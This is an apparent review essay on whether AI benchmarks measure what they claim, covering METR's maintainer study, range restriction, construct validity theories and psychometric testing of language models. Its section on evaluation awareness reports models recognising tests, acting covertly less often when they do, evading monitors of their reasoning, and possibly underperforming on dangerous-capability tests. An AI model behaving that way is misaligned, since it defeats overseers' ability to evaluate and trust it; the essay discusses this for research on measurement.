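METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) compares the two standards. METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, recruited four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects to review 296 changes by five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025. The maintainers did not know whether a human or a model had written each change. To measure how strict they were, METR included 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged years earlier. The maintainers accepted 68 percent of these, so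 METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68. A model with a 34 percent acceptance rate would therefore score 50.

Even after this correction, the maintainers' scores were 24 points below those from the automated tests, and the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the tests. Some of these changes were merely verbose or ignored the project's style, while others broke other parts of the program or did not fix the problem. METR doesn't conclude that the models were incapable of better work. A human programmer gets comments from the maintainer and tries again, but the models had only one attempt and no instructions about the maintainers' standards.

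Automated tests can also be too strict. Programmers write them to check one particular change, so they may reject a different solution that works, as OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise coding evaluations* points out. METR looked for such wrongful rejections in a small sample and found them in 1 of 27 issues, so they can't offset much of the 24-point gap.

METR found weaker evidence that the gap was growing. The maintainers' scores rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the test scores (standard error 5.5), but the difference shrank to 4.1 points (standard error 12.1) when METR included only models that were the best available when released. In one of the three projects, the trend went the other way. The study supports the claim that maintainers' scores are lower than test scores, but it doesn't establish how fast useful performance is improving.

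### Rankings hold up better than scores

Bean, Hafner and colleagues write in *When high scores don't mean high intelligence* that benchmark scores keep improving while real-world applications are "much less effective". The results of the medical study and METR's study are consistent with this. But benchmark scores can still rank two models correctly even when they misstate how good each one is.

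The classic evidence comes from image recognition. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues made a new test set for ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, by repeating the original procedure as closely as they could (*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, 2019). Accuracy was 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new test, but the models stayed in nearly the same order, and gains on the old test went with even larger gains on the new one. This suggests that years of competition had taught developers more than the old test's quirks, because otherwise the top models should have lost the most accuracy.

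For a harsher test, Salaudeen and Hardt (2024) built *ImageNot*, a dataset similar in size to ImageNet but deliberately unlike it. They trained the best-known model designs of the ImageNet era on it from scratch, and the designs ranked in the same order as they had on ImageNet.

Rankings of language models are less stable, partly because developers have prepared their models for different tests. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2025) gave 61 models the same practice for each of 24 benchmarks before testing them on it, and the rankings then agreed much better across benchmarks. Comparing models after equal preparation is useful to a researcher, but a company that uses a model as delivered also needs to know how well the developer has prepared it.

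For example, the Center for AI Safety built an AI judge to replace its human evaluators on the Remote Labor Index, which covers professional work. The judge was calibrated on older models and scored newer ones far too high, giving 17.9 percent instead of 6.25 to GPT-5.5 and 18.8 percent instead of 8.33 to Claude Opus 4.8. Yet its ranking of all the models agreed closely with the human ranking (rank correlation 0.90, where 1 means identical order).

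Scores on realistic work have risen along with scores on ordinary benchmarks. Patwardhan and colleagues found roughly linear improvement on GDPval, and the best result on the Remote Labor Index grew more than sixteenfold in 13 months. This is strong evidence that benchmark progress is real, but weaker evidence that any particular benchmark measures what the work requires. Newer models tend to have better training and more computing power, so almost any two scores will rise together from one generation to the next, whether or not they reflect a general ability.

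### Why scores say little about the leading models

A test can rank models well overall and still be of little use for choosing among the best, because of what statisticians call *range restriction*. If a university admits only applicants with very high entrance scores, those scores will barely predict which of its students get the best grades, because the scores are all so similar.

Suppose someone tests many models, old and new, and finds a correlation of 0.9 between their benchmark scores and their performance at checking invoices. If both quantities are rescaled to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) of 1, the best prediction of a model's performance is 0.9 times its score. The scores account for 0.9² = 0.81 of the variance (the square of the standard deviation) in performance, and the remaining 0.19 comes from everything the benchmark misses.

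Now take only the leading models, and suppose that their scores have one fifth of the full spread. The variance of their scores is 0.2² = 0.04, so the part of their performance that the scores can predict has a variance of only 0.81 × 0.04 = 0.0324. The part that the benchmark misses is as large as before, 0.19. The total is 0.2224, and the new correlation is

r′ = √(0.0324 / 0.2224) ≈ 0.38

In general, if r is the correlation across all models and u is the spread of the smaller group's scores as a fraction of the full spread,

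r′ = ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

The correlation would still be 0.72 with half the full spread, but only 0.20 with a tenth of it. If the scores and outcomes follow bell curves, then at a correlation of 0.9 the model with the higher score is also the better one in about 86 percent of random pairs. At 0.38 this falls to about 62 percent, not much better than the 50 percent expected by chance.

The calculation assumes that the relationship is linear and that what the benchmark misses varies as much among leading models as among the rest. These assumptions may not hold exactly. For instance, if all the leading developers trained their models in the same way, the models might also differ less in what the benchmark misses, and the correlation would not fall as far.

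Real results look much like this. Epoch's leading models are within a few points of one another on its index, and Epoch's publications differ by two points on Fable 5.1, which Lee puts at 164 and Mantell and Stewart at 166. Models that tie on such an index could still differ by 17 points at work. Similarly, in METR's study, 61 of GPT-5's changes and 63 of Claude Sonnet 4.5's passed the automated tests, but GPT-5 was substantially weaker on code quality. Both the tests and the maintainers' judgments showed a large improvement from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had 30 changes that passed the tests, to its successor Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had 51.

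Range restriction weakens correlations but doesn't inflate scores, so it can't explain the 24 points that METR's models lost or the gap between the medical models' scores alone and their users' scores. It also doesn't explain why the simulated patients predicted real people's choices poorly. In 26 of 30 combinations of model and scenario, the simulated patients chose the right course of action either every time or never, so their scores covered the full range. They predicted poorly because the test left out something that mattered.

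The correlation also depends on which models a researcher includes. Adding a few very weak models can raise it without making the benchmark better at separating the models a buyer would consider. The company with the invoices can use published scores to rule out weak models, but to choose between two good ones it should try both on a sample of its own invoices.

### When a model recognises the test

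A model that can tell it is being tested may behave differently than it would in real use, even if the test copies the real task perfectly. Researchers call this recognition *evaluation awareness*. When a model treats a simulated office as an exam, Bronfenbrenner's condition isn't met, because the model isn't responding to the environment the investigator had in mind. Models can learn to recognise tests from their training text, which includes benchmarks and articles about AI testing. Tests also often contain unrealistic details, such as a made-up company with only four emails in its archive, one of which contains a password.

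Needham and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, measured how well models can tell tests from real use. They asked models to classify 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets, some from tests and some from actual conversations. Given a random test and a random real conversation, Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the test as more likely to be a test 83 percent of the time, compared with 92 percent for people and 50 percent by chance. Both models and people did better when the transcript showed an agent at work than when it showed a chat.

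The problem persists in newer models. According to *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, which describes the company's safety tests, reports more signs of evaluation awareness than in the previous model. In some tests, the model was also better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. That makes awareness harder to measure, because researchers often look for it by searching the reasoning for remarks about being tested, and they will miss any recognition the model doesn't write down. Such a remark also doesn't prove that the model would have acted differently if it hadn't thought it was being tested.

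Researchers have to vary a model's awareness of being tested to find out whether it changes the model's behaviour. OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research did this in a 2025 study of covert actions, such as hiding relevant information from a user. Special training reduced the rate of these actions in OpenAI's o3 model from 13 percent to 0.4 percent across a set of test situations. But the researchers found that models acted covertly less often when they recognised a test than when they didn't, so part of the improvement may not appear in ordinary use.

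How much evaluation awareness matters depends on what the test is for. Psychologists distinguish tests of maximum performance, which measure how well someone can do, from tests of typical performance, which measure what someone usually does. Recognising a mathematics test can't give a model an ability it lacks, though it may affect how much work the model puts in. The main exception among tests of ability is a test of dangerous abilities, such as helping to make a weapon, on which a model might deliberately do badly to avoid restrictions. Tests of honesty, obedience to rules and willingness to cheat measure typical performance, and a model that behaves well only when it detects a test can get an excellent score on all of them. For the company with the invoices, evaluation awareness probably makes little difference to whether the model can add up a column, but it could make a large difference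 to whether the model admits that it couldn't read a scan or makes up the total.

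## How construct validity is argued for and checked

Researchers have to argue from indirect evidence that a benchmark measures reasoning or the understanding of other minds, because no single outcome counts as having either ability. By contrast, a company that uses a model to process invoices can compare the model's benchmark score with its work on real invoices. Researchers also disagree about what the argument for a cognitive benchmark must establish.

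### What benchmark papers offer as evidence

The survey of 445 benchmarks that Bean and colleagues published in November 2025 shows how often benchmark papers argue for their construct validity. The researchers started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. They searched titles and abstracts for "benchmark" together with "LLM" or "language model", which left 2,189. A language model screened out most of the unsuitable ones, and 29 experts reviewed the remaining 522 by hand. The papers date from 2018 to 2024, so the survey misses GDPval and the Remote Labor Index. It also misses benchmarks that companies released without submitting them to these conferences.

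One expert coded each paper with a long questionnaire, and a second expert repeated the work for 46 papers. Their agreement, measured by a statistic called the Brennan–Prediger kappa, averaged .524, where 0 is what guessing would produce and 1 is perfect agreement. The formula is

κ = (p − 1/q) / (1 − 1/q)

where p is the share of cases in which the two experts agree and q is the number of possible answers. On a yes-or-no question, a kappa of .524 means that they agreed about 76 percent of the time. Differences of a few points between the survey's percentages therefore mean little, but its main findings don't depend on such small differences.

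Most papers (78.2 percent) defined what their benchmark was meant to measure, though the experts judged nearly half of these definitions to be contested. Fewer than 10 percent of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Only 16.0 percent of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Many designers took at least some of their items from easily available sources, which can introduce hidden regularities. For example, people sit the AIME, an American mathematics competition, without a calculator, so its problems use numbers that are easy to work with. A model's score on these problems doesn't predict how well it will handle awkward numbers.

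Of the papers, 53.4 percent offered evidence of construct validity. This counts even papers that argued only that their tasks resembled real programming or captured what users want. About a third compared their benchmark with others for similar abilities, and about a third compared models with people. Bean and colleagues also recommend studying a model's mistakes. If most are formatting errors, the benchmark is partly measuring something other than the ability it is named for.

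Whether any of this is enough depends on what construct validity is. Psychologists have developed three main answers.

### A construct as a place in a network

Cronbach and Meehl (1955) argue in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* that, in science, making clear what something is means stating the laws in which it occurs. They call a connected set of such laws, which may be statistical, a *nomological network*. Some of the laws connect constructs with one another. Others connect constructs with things people can observe, and the network could not be tested without them. A construct is defined by its place in the network, so a test measures the construct if its scores behave as the laws imply.

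In their main example, a test correlates .50 with how much students' palms sweat when someone tells them they have failed a psychology exam. The test can be used to predict sweating without any interpretation of what it measures. But if the test's author says it measures proneness to anxiety, a critic can reply that it measures academic ambition. Suppose the test also correlates .45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of how tense a student is, .55 with how badly electric shocks disrupt the student's thinking, and .68 with an existing anxiety scale, but hardly at all with social class or career aims. The theory of anxiety, unlike the theory of ambition, predicts this pattern, so the author's interpretation is now well supported.

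On this account, validity comes in degrees, and researchers can sometimes set limits on it. If creativity is by definition independent of knowledge, and a creativity test correlates .40 with a test of arithmetic knowledge, then at least .40² = 16 percent of the variance in its scores is unrelated to creativity. If the creativity test also correlates .60 with success on a practical problem that requires some creativity, then perhaps .60² = 36 percent of the variance reflects creativity. The share that reflects creativity would then lie between 36 and 84 percent. The lower limit is only tentative, because scores on the test and success on the problem may both also depend on something other than creativity.

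Few psychologists have followed this advice. Schimmack concludes in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* that, as a result, the construct validity of many popular psychological measures is unknown. AI researchers who borrow a human test can't assume somebody has already validated it.

### Validating what people conclude from a score

Cronbach and Meehl also wrote that "One does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences." Samuel Messick, and later Michael Kane, built their accounts of validity around this idea. A score can support one conclusion but not another, so it makes no sense to call a test valid without saying which conclusion its scores are meant to support. People also act on scores, for instance when they hire or reject an applicant, so Messick defined validity in 1989 as a judgment about how well evidence and theory support both the inferences and the actions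 based on a score. In Kane's account, the person who uses a score has to state and justify the assumptions that lead from the score to its interpretation and use.

A GSM8K score of 95 percent could support the conclusion that a model will solve about 95 percent of similar school problems, if the items are a fair sample and the answer key is correct. Concluding that the model can check invoices unsupervised requires much more, including some idea of what happens when it approves a wrong total. The American professional standards on testing now define validity as the degree to which evidence and theory support an interpretation of test scores for a proposed use.

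### An attribute that causes the score

In *The Concept of Validity*, Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004) return to the simpler question of whether a test measures what it is supposed to measure. They argue that the attribute must exist and that variations in it must cause variations in the test results.

Borsboom's doctoral thesis, *Conceptual Issues in Psychological Measurement*, gives the reasoning at greater length. Nobody can measure something that doesn't exist. If the attribute exists but has no effect on the results, the instrument is measuring something else or nothing. A correlation can't replace this causal link. Height and weight correlate at about .80, yet a bathroom scale doesn't measure height. A metre stick still measures length when all the rods in a set are the same length, even though the correlation between true length and the reading is then zero.

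Borsboom uses similar examples against the rival accounts. A network that describes intelligence as whatever goes with more general knowledge and less crime would also fit many other traits. Borsboom challenges the view that only interpretations can be valid by inventing a test whose only item is to write down a number between 70 and 130. On that view, the interpretation "these scores measure no psychological attribute" is valid because it is well supported, but the test is worthless.

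On the causal account, an intelligence test is valid only if differences in intelligence between people cause differences in their scores. Other causes can affect the scores too, and intelligence doesn't have to be a thing inside each person that produces that person's score. Borsboom separates validity from accuracy of measurement, so a crude test can be valid.

### The case for networks in AI

Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, argues that AI researchers should adopt Cronbach and Meehl's account. The causal account would require them to show that reasoning exists inside a language model as a real attribute, which nobody can currently do. They could stop speaking of models' abilities altogether, but Freiesleben considers this too restrictive because such talk helps people describe and predict what models do.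 Messick and Kane's account avoids the question of whether reasoning exists in the model, but it gives little help in defining reasoning, which is what AI researchers disagree about.

Freiesleben also thinks detailed networks are easier to build for language models than for people. Psychologists struggle to build them because they can't give the same people dozens of long tests, but researchers can give a model as many as they want.

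Freiesleben proposes building a benchmark in four steps:

1. Researchers describe the ability before they write any items. They list the tasks that belong to reasoning, such as continuing a sequence of numbers or judging a logical argument, and state how reasoning should relate to other abilities. Freiesleben starts from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll model of human abilities, in which reasoning should go together with working memory, the ability to hold information in mind while using it.
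2. They build a benchmark for each task and check its quality. The items must represent the task and must not appear in the models' training data. Two independent benchmarks for the same task should give similar results.
3. They combine the task scores into a weighted average for reasoning, compute it for many models, and test the expected relations. Reasoning scores should rise with working memory scores and be roughly unrelated to scores for emotional intelligence.
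4. If the results don't fit, they revise the benchmarks or the network and test again.

### What the rival accounts can answer

A follower of Messick and Kane can accept all four steps and still consider them incomplete. Kane holds that conclusions about theoretical constructs usually need a network, as Freiesleben acknowledges. But no one can tell from a network whether a score is high enough to justify a decision. Freiesleben would give this question more weight once people start to draw legal or ethical consequences from benchmark scores. They already do, since the European Union's AI Act refers to benchmarks as indicators for classifying models by systemic risk, as Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) note in *Measurement to Meaning*.

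A more basic objection, from a follower of Borsboom, is that fitting a network doesn't show what the test measures. Freiesleben replies that if a causal structure exists, correlations should follow from it, so a good fit is at least necessary. As the example of the rods shows, this holds only when the test-takers differ enough, and leading models often don't. But across generations of models, most scores rise together anyway, so the predicted link between reasoning and working memory is easy to confirm. Predictions that two scores will *not* be related are more informative, because general progress makes them hard to satisfy.

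Borsboom distinguishes measuring an attribute from building an index, such as a figure for social status that combines income, education and neighbourhood. The components determine the index, whereas a measured attribute is supposed to determine the readings. By this standard, Freiesleben's reasoning score, a weighted average of task scores, is an index rather than a measurement unless someone shows that a common ability determines the task scores.

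Borsboom and colleagues want validation research to study the processes by which an attribute affects the test score. Research on the inner workings of models might do this. Researchers can study such processes more directly in a neural network than in a brain, because they can change a component and run the same test again. Qu and Gomes did so to study how irrelevant clauses mislead Llama-3.3-70B. Freiesleben objects that most such findings are about narrow matters, such as facts about Paris or the addition of two numbers, and that nobody has mapped a complex ability like reasoning in this way.

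A mechanism found inside one Llama model also explains only how that model gets its answers, not why one model scores higher than another. Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden describe the reverse problem in *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables*, where a causal relation found in differences between people doesn't automatically apply within one person. To explain differences between models, researchers would have to find a corresponding process in many models, measure how well it works without using the benchmark, and show that changing it changes the scores. They could even make copies of one model that differ only in the strength of that process, a kind of experiment that psychologists can't run on people. Findings of this sort could meet Borsboom's demand, but so far they haven't done so for reasoning. Researchers would also need a reason to call the process "reasoning", so they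 would have to say what reasoning is expected to do, much as Cronbach and Meehl proposed.

### Starting from the claim

Salaudeen and colleagues point out that benchmark users often already have a score and want to know what claims it supports. They first ask whether a claim is about a *criterion*, which can be measured directly, or a construct.

Salaudeen and colleagues' main example is GPQA, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. If the claim is only that a model answers such questions accurately, the score measures this directly. The remaining checks are whether the questions cover the three fields and whether the result holds in other settings, which they call *external validity*. If the claim is that a model with a higher GPQA score will do better on a doctoral qualifying exam, the most important evidence is a comparison with results on that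 exam, which doesn't require defining scientific reasoning. If the claim is that the model has a general ability to reason, it requires a full argument for construct validity. Any of these claims may also require examining what happens when people rely on the score.

As in Messick and Kane's account, the evidence required depends on the conclusion. However, Salaudeen and colleagues don't treat every kind of validity as part of construct validity, because they don't want a vague construct to prevent a useful prediction. The company with the invoices, for example, can leave the question of reasoning open. For claims about a construct, Salaudeen and colleagues turn to Cronbach and Meehl, but concede that no explicit network for AI constructs exists yet. Their framework is therefore more useful for showing that a claim is too broad than for defending a broad claim.

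### Theory of mind under the three accounts

*Theory of mind* is the ability to infer what others believe and intend. Psychologists often test it with stories. For example, Anna puts her keys in a drawer and leaves, and Ben moves them to a bag. Where will Anna look for them? To answer "in the drawer", a reader has to separate Anna's belief from the facts. Strachan and colleagues (2024) gave tests of this general kind to language models and people. Ullman (2023) changed such stories slightly so that the right answer was different. If the drawer is made of glass, for instance, Anna can see that it is empty. *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (Sohail, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) reports that models often match or outperform people on story tests, but fail when researchers make simple changes to them.

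Sohail and colleagues used games instead, so that a player had to act on its expectations about an opponent. They compared 251 people with 2,099 repeated runs of only four models. In the inspection game, the player is an employee who decides in each of 150 rounds whether to work or shirk, while an employer decides whether to inspect. The employer was a computer program that adapted to the player's choices and took into account what the player might expect. In some runs, the researchers told the model to predict the employer's move before choosing its own.

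| Player | Average payoff, ordinary prompt | Average payoff, predicting first | Accuracy of the predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 14.2 | 22.4 | worse than chance |
| DeepSeek | 18.0 | 25.1 | about chance |
| GPT-4.1 | 18.5 | 27.8 | better than chance |
| GPT-5 | 26.6 | not tested | not tested |
| People | about 27 | not tested | not tested |

With the ordinary prompt, DeepSeek shirked in almost every round. Predicting first helped all three models tested this way. But Gemini's payoff rose by more than half even though its predictions were worse than guesses, so better knowledge of the opponent can't explain its gain. Groups that changed their move more often also tended to earn more, so part of the gain may have come from less rigid play.

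The other game was rock-paper-scissors against programs of three levels of sophistication. GPT-5 earned more than people at every level and was the only player that did better as its opponents became more sophisticated. But the models saw a record of the last ten rounds and had no time limit, while people had to remember earlier rounds and choose within three seconds. Also, although the human players thought they were facing a person, the opponents were programs without beliefs, and a player could win by learning a program's habits.

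On Cronbach and Meehl's account, a model with a theory of mind should do well on familiar stories, altered stories and games. If it passes only the familiar stories, its score on them is poor evidence of the ability. GPT-5's results in the games fit the expected pattern, but the pattern can be checked only if the same models take all the tests, and GPT-5 didn't exist when Strachan and Ullman did their studies. The 2,099 agents don't provide the necessary correlations either, because hundreds of runs of one model are more like one person tested many times than like hundreds of people. A supporter of this account would call the evidence for GPT-5 encouraging but incomplete.

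Messick and Kane would first ask what someone intends to conclude from the study. It supports the claim that GPT-5, when given a record of recent rounds, can adapt to these opponents at least as well as the young adults who took part. It doesn't support using GPT-5 as a counsellor on the grounds that it understands people. Sohail and colleagues mention that people already use chatbots for therapy and emotional support, where a model has to judge users' feelings from what they write. Evidence for that use would have to come from such conversations and cover the harm done when the model misjudges someone.

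On the causal account, neither the high scores nor the failures settle whether the test is valid. Failing the altered stories shows that something other than tracking beliefs affects a language model's answers, but Borsboom allows a score to have several causes. The test is valid if differences in the ability to represent beliefs are among them. Sohail and colleagues tried to get closer to the process behind players' moves by fitting mathematical models of decision-making to them. In the inspection game, the model that best fit both people and GPT-5 describes a player who considers how its own moves influence the opponent. The same model best fit Gemini when it predicted first, even though its predictions were bad, so a good fit is weak evidence about the underlying process. People who gave more weight to their influence on the opponent also earned more, but each language model's runs were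 too alike to test this link meaningfully.

Sohail and colleagues acknowledge they can't give a mechanistic explanation, because the companies don't publish the inner workings of the models. They cite research on open models that found internal activity corresponding to another person's perspective. If weakening that activity lowered scores on stories and games but not on, say, arithmetic, that would support Borsboom's second condition. For now, on the causal account, nobody knows whether these tests are valid for language models.

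### When the test and the theory disagree

The prediction that a model will pass both the familiar and the altered stories rests on at least three assumptions: that the network is right, that the tests measure the construct, and that the researchers ran the experiment properly. If the model passes the familiar stories but fails the altered ones, at least one assumption is false, but the result alone doesn't show which. Philosophers call this the *Duhem–Quine problem*, after Pierre Duhem and W. V. Quine, who argued that scientists can never test a hypothesis entirely on its own.

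All three are possible here. The familiar stories may measure memory of similar stories. The network may be wrong for machines, because a model could track beliefs but apply this ability less consistently than people do. Or the altered stories may be faulty, for instance if the model tracks beliefs well but overlooks the word "glass".

When a test result conflicts with the evidence used to check it, Cronbach and Meehl advise researchers to doubt whichever has less support, and this can change over time. Psychologists first valued the Binet scale, an early intelligence test, because its results agreed with teachers' judgments. Once other evidence supported the test, psychologists no longer counted it against the test when teachers called a child with an IQ of 135 stupid. They asked instead what had misled the teachers.

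Freiesleben thinks that AI researchers should usually suspect the benchmark first, since benchmark designers have only begun to develop rigorous methods. That is reasonable when a benchmark has obvious faults, but the networks are no better established for AI, because their evidence comes from people. Freiesleben mentions studies suggesting that language models can score extremely high on reasoning and very low on working memory, which would be very strange in people. The working memory test may be bad, or a machine that can reread everything in its prompt may really be able to reason well with poor working memory.

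Researchers can narrow down the possibilities by testing one assumption at a time. To check for careless reading, they can ask the model whether the drawer is transparent before asking where Anna will look. They can also write new alterations that can't be in the training data. If they revise the network, Cronbach and Meehl require them to test it on fresh data, so that it doesn't merely fit the results that prompted the revision. New models are an easy source of fresh data. Revising the network also changes what the construct means. Someone who decides that a model can have a theory of mind and still ignore what Anna plainly sees is no longer using the term as psychologists do, and should say so when reporting the score.

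## Whether a human test measures the same thing in a machine

In the inspection game, GPT-5 earned about as many points as people did. Concluding from this that the two have about the same amount of theory of mind assumes that points depend on theory of mind in the same way for both. Psychologists call this condition *measurement invariance*. They often check it before comparing two groups of people, such as native and non-native speakers of the test's language, but researchers rarely check it when comparing people with AI systems.

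### Intercepts and loadings

A simple statistical model of a test score is

score = intercept + loading × ability + error

The ability is a *latent variable*, an unobserved quantity that explains why answers to different items vary together. The intercept is the average score of test-takers whose ability is 0. The loading is how many points the score rises per unit of ability, and the error covers everything else, such as lucky guesses.

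Suppose that in people, a reasoning test has an intercept of 0 and a loading of 0.8. Ignoring error, a person who scores 1.6 has an ability of 1.6 / 0.8 = 2.0. Suppose also that language models have had so much practice with this kind of question that even a poor reasoner does well, so their intercept is 1.5 and their loading only 0.2. A model that scores 1.6 then has an ability of (1.6 − 1.5) / 0.2 = 0.5, a quarter of the person's. A model with an ability of 0 would score 1.5, which would be read as an ability of almost 1.9 using the human figures. Differences between scores also mislead, because a gain of 0.4 points means 0.5 more ability in a person but 2.0 more in a model.

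Invariance comes in weaker and stronger forms. *Metric invariance* requires only equal loadings. If the loading were 0.8 in both groups and the intercepts 0 and 1, a lead of 0.8 points would mean one unit of ability among people and also among models. But a score of 1.6 would still mean an ability of 2.0 in a person and 0.75 in a model. To compare levels across the groups, researchers also need equal intercepts, a condition that psychologists usually call *strong* invariance. The full condition, which the psychologist William Meredith defined in 1993, is stricter still:

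F(X | ξ, g) = F(X | ξ)

Here X is the score, ξ the ability, g the group and F the distribution of scores. Among test-takers with the same ability, the whole distribution, including the spread of the errors, must be the same in every group.

Researchers can't observe the ability directly, so they estimate the loadings from how strongly the items vary together. If the errors are unrelated, the covariance of two items is the product of their loadings and the variance of the ability in the group. With loadings of 0.8 and 0.5 and a variance of 1, the covariance is 0.4. If everyone in the group has the same ability, the covariance is 0, however good the items are. The estimates therefore depend on who the respondents are and how much they differ.

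### The argument against giving human tests to AI

Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that researchers should stop evaluating AI with human tests and develop new ones for AI. Their argument has five premises:

1. A psychological test is a calibrated instrument. Its developers fit a measurement model to answers from a defined population, such as English-speaking adults aged 18 to 89, and the scores get their meaning from that model.
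2. A language model doesn't belong to this population, so the loadings may be different for it.
3. The construct may not fit either. Psychologists derived personality traits from the ways in which people, who have bodies and social lives, differ from one another. Models may differ in other ways.
4. Scores are comparable across two populations only if measurement invariance holds.
5. Nobody has shown that it holds between people and models, and where researchers have looked at personality tests, it has failed.

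Sühr and colleagues conclude that treating a model's score as a measurement of the human trait is an "ontological error". They compare it to attaching a heart rate monitor to a robot arm, where a reading of 0 would not mean that the robot was dead.

They add that many comparisons between models and people were unlikely to show a difference. In one reference sample, people's average scores on the Big Five personality traits lay between 2.89 and 3.66 on a scale from 1 to 5. Such tests include reverse-scored items, where agreement counts against the trait. A model that answers 4 to everything scores 4 on an ordinary item and 2 on a reversed one. If the test has equal numbers of each, the model averages 3, which is within the range of the human averages.

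The premises show that comparing models with people requires evidence that is usually missing, but not that models lack the ability. In the invented example, invariance fails badly, yet the model has some of the ability, and its score rises slowly as that ability increases. Sühr and colleagues themselves write that when invariance fails, either the test is flawed or the construct differs between the groups, and that nobody can prove that models lack personality.

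Many uses of a human test also don't require invariance between people and models. Ranking models only requires a test that works the same way in all of them. As with GSM8K, a model's score on a fair sample of bar exam questions still predicts how it will do on similar questions, whatever the loadings are in people. The argument therefore doesn't justify the call to stop using human tests, only the narrower conclusion that nobody should interpret a model's score on the human scale before checking that the scale applies.

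### One model asked 400 times, or 50 models

Personality questionnaires provide the clearest examples of human tests failing to measure the same thing in a machine. *Cognitive Phantoms in LLMs Through the Lens of Latent Variables* (Peereboom, Schwabe and Kleinberg, 2024) compared the answers of 365 people to two questionnaires with about 400 sets of answers from each of three GPT models. One questionnaire, the HEXACO-60, has ten items for each of six traits, such as extraversion. The other covers dark traits, such as sadistic cruelty. The study used *factor analysis*, which looks for a small number of latent variables that could explain how the answers vary together.

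People's answers to the HEXACO-60 grouped largely as the theory predicts, though with an extra factor. The groupings for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were mostly arbitrary. In both models, the first factor was almost entirely reverse-scored items, which could happen if the model agreed with more statements in some runs than in others, whatever the statements said. Their answers on the dark traits had too little in common for a factor analysis. GPT-4 Turbo gave the same answer to some items in every run, so the researchers couldn't analyse its answers at all.

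Average scores would have hidden these problems. GPT-3.5 scored higher than people on sadistic cruelty. But in its answers, cruelty correlated positively with honesty and humility (.40), whereas in people the correlation was negative (−.33).

Two years later, Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026), in *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, found much more order. They gave 50 models 45 questionnaires on subjects such as personality, emotions, values and well-being, and reduced each model's answers on each questionnaire to one score. A single component, a weighted sum of the 45 scores, accounted for 47.1 percent of their variance, and the next accounted for 12.0 percent.

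Plisiecki and colleagues call the first component the "Pinocchio dimension". Models that scored high on it tended to agree more with statements about inner life, such as feelings and bodily sensations, and less with socially desirable statements. This interpretation rests on ratings of the items' content by three people who didn't know the hypothesis. The six properties they rated explained only 22.1 percent of the variation in how items related to the component, so the interpretation is partial.

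The two studies are compatible because they counted different things as respondents. Peereboom and colleagues counted each run of a model as a respondent. Runs of one model have the same parameters and differ only in the random choice of tokens and the temperature setting. A stable trait would hardly vary between runs, so it would add almost nothing to the covariance of the items, leaving noise and habits of answering. Plisiecki and colleagues counted each model once. Models differ in their training, so they can differ in stable traits.

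Peereboom and colleagues saw this difficulty and replied that even if a model is more like an individual than a population, cruelty and honesty should still be negatively correlated. That isn't certain, because one person's answers on different days may not vary in the same way as the answers of different people.

The later study doesn't show that the questionnaires are valid for models either. They are supposed to measure many separate traits in people, but a large part of the variation in models is explained by one tendency that none of the questionnaires was designed to measure.

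Even a questionnaire written specifically for AI can produce consistent self-descriptions that reveal little about how models behave. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, wrote 300 items about things that models do, such as refusing ambiguous requests or adding disclaimers. Twenty-five models answered each item 30 times, and the analysis gave each model the weight of one respondent. It produced five factors, which reappeared almost unchanged in the second half of the runs. Yet the models' self-descriptions correlated on average only .09 with people's ratings of their behaviour. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, described itself as far less guarded than the average model, while people rated it slightly more guarded.

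### Whether items that are hard for people are hard for models

These studies concern traits, and their lesson applies only partly to abilities. A personality item has no correct answer, and a model can agree that it enjoys parties without this being true in any sense. An ability item requires the model to do something. If a model solves an unfamiliar equation, and neither contamination nor a shortcut explains its success, it has some mathematical ability. The questionnaire results are therefore not evidence that ability tests measure nothing in models. But how strongly a correct answer depends on the ability may differ between people and models, so comparing the two requires the same caution.

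Researchers can check this one item at a time. For items with right and wrong answers, a common model is

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−a(θ − b)</sup>)

where θ is the test-taker's ability, b the item's difficulty, and a its discrimination, meaning how sharply the chance of success rises with ability. Discrimination plays the part of the loading, and difficulty that of the intercept. An item shows *differential item functioning* if members of two groups who have the same ability don't have the same chance of getting it right. With a discrimination of 1, a person whose ability equals the item's difficulty succeeds half the time. If the item is one unit easier for models, a model with the same ability succeeds 73 percent of the time.

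In *Identifying Items on Which Humans and Chatbots Diverge Using Differential Item Functioning*, Zeinfeld, Strugatski and colleagues applied this method to answers from students and six chatbots on a chemistry test and a university entrance exam. Subject experts then examined the flagged items to work out what makes a question unusually easy or hard for a chatbot.

A simpler check is whether the items that people find hard are also hard for models. If strong invariance held, the order of difficulty should be nearly the same. *Do LLMs Give Psychometrically Plausible Responses in Educational Assessments?* (Säuberli, Frassinelli and Plank, 2025) compares the share of students who got an item right with the probability that each of 18 models gave to the right answer. *LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction* (2026) reports similar comparisons for the American licensing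 exams for doctors (USMLE) and physician assistants (PANCE). *RIDE* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compares the error rates of 35 models on 2,000 math problems with difficulty ratings on a scale made for human competitors.

| Items | Models | Correlation with human difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Cambridge English reading, lower intermediate | All 18 models | .32 to .56 |
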